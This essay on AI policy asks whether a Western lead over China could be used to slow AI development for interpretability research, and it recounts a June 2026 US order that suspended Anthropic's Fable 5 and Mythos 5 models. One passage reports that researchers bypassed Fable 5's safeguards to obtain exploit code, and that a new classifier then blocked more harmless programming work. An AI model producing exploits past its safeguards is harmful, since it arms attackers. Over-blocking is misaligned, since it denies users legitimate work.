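Some people who do worry about AI oppose the argument for a different reason. They think that describing AI as a race between democracies and autocracies makes it harder for anyone to slow down. Politicians who believe they are in a race will want to protect their lead, and will fear losing if they use it to slow down. The other side will hear that the United States intends to win and will speed up. On this view, the rivals should instead agree on limits that each can verify, which would not require either side to be ahead.

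In the spring of 2026, President Trump delayed an executive order that would have set up a voluntary system for reporting advanced AI releases. He said he didn't want to threaten America's lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Voluntary reporting would have slowed developers very little compared with the delay that Amodei had in mind. Trump signed a reduced version of the order a few weeks later.

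Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap contains the same tension. One of its aims is to make the whole industry safer without "slowing the AI development of democracies relative to that of autocracies". Using up a lead means slowing down relative to a rival, so a government that strictly followed this aim could never use the security buffer.

Amodei could answer that the competition exists regardless of what anyone calls it, and that a country with a lead at least has the option to wait. An agreement with China would also be hard to verify. These are good reasons to want a lead, but they don't show that a government with one will choose to wait.

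### Who would decide to wait?

Amodei writes that "we" may be able to spend part of the lead, but he does not specify who would decide. The models belong to competing companies, not to the group of democracies that holds the lead. In footnote 11, he doubts that even companies within democracies could slow down.

Suppose American developers are two years ahead of China, but the leading company is only two months ahead of its nearest American rival. If that company stops for a year to work on interpretability, it will lose its lead after two months. Chip controls will have removed the pressure from China, but not from its American rivals. The companies would have to stop together, which would require an agreement between them or a government order.

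In June 2026 the US government showed that it could halt use of a model within hours, although it did so for a different reason.

### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

On Tuesday 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners working on cyber defence. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, the government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop any foreign national, including its own employees, from using either version inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

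Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It later emerged that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos 5 unusually dangerous. It still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming work more often.

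The government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. In exchange, Anthropic promised to detect and deal with security risks proactively, as DW reported, and to give the government earlier access to its most advanced models. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) mentions a report that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

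According to Lawfare, the order was the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Until then, it had used them mostly on chips. Amodei had proposed using export controls to hold back China so that American developers would have time to be careful, but the order held back an American developer in a year when the government was also approving chip sales to China. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the order "baffling" because of this inconsistency.

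The order did not advance interpretability. The government was concerned that people might misuse the model, and Anthropic addressed that concern with a filter. A longer ban might even have slowed safety research, because it would have kept any foreign interpretability researchers at Anthropic from studying the company's best model.

But the episode did answer part of the question Amodei left open. The government needs neither a new law nor proof of disaster to decide that a developer must wait. The Center for American Progress argues that the order turned voluntary government testing into de facto licensing. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. The June order shows why those conditions matter. Anthropic argued that no leading developer could release anything if every narrow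 way round a model's safeguards justified a ban.

The order also applied to the use of a finished model, so a company could still train its next one. Amodei, by contrast, wanted to delay the building of truly powerful AI.

### Has anyone waited for interpretability?

No developer is known to have delayed a model so that interpretability could catch up. The delays of 2026 had other causes. OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or paused some training because of the summer's break-ins. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

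Amodei wrote about using part of a lead of one or two years. In the nearest example, which was much shorter, Anthropic gave a group including interpretability researchers 24 hours to test Claude Mythos Preview before its staff used the model as an agent.

Any longer delay would need rules about who must slow down and when. Anthropic may propose some in a policy framework on the pace of AI development, which its roadmap targets for 15 January 2027. Anthropic now thinks governments may need to control how fast developers build AI, as well as block the release of dangerous systems, because AI that automates AI research could make progress too fast for safety work to keep up. It is especially concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors.

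A proposal of this kind could supply the step missing from the 2025 argument by specifying which body decides when to slow down, what evidence it would need, how to check that every company had complied, and how long a slowdown should last if China is only months behind. Anthropic hasn't committed to answering any of these questions, and the roadmap allows it to publish its reasons for deciding against a proposal.

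There isn't much time to put such a proposal into effect. Anthropic thinks AI could plausibly do the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, within weeks or months of the framework's due date. The roadmap's description of the framework doesn't mention interpretability, so even a successful proposal might buy time without reserving any for the research Amodei wanted to protect.
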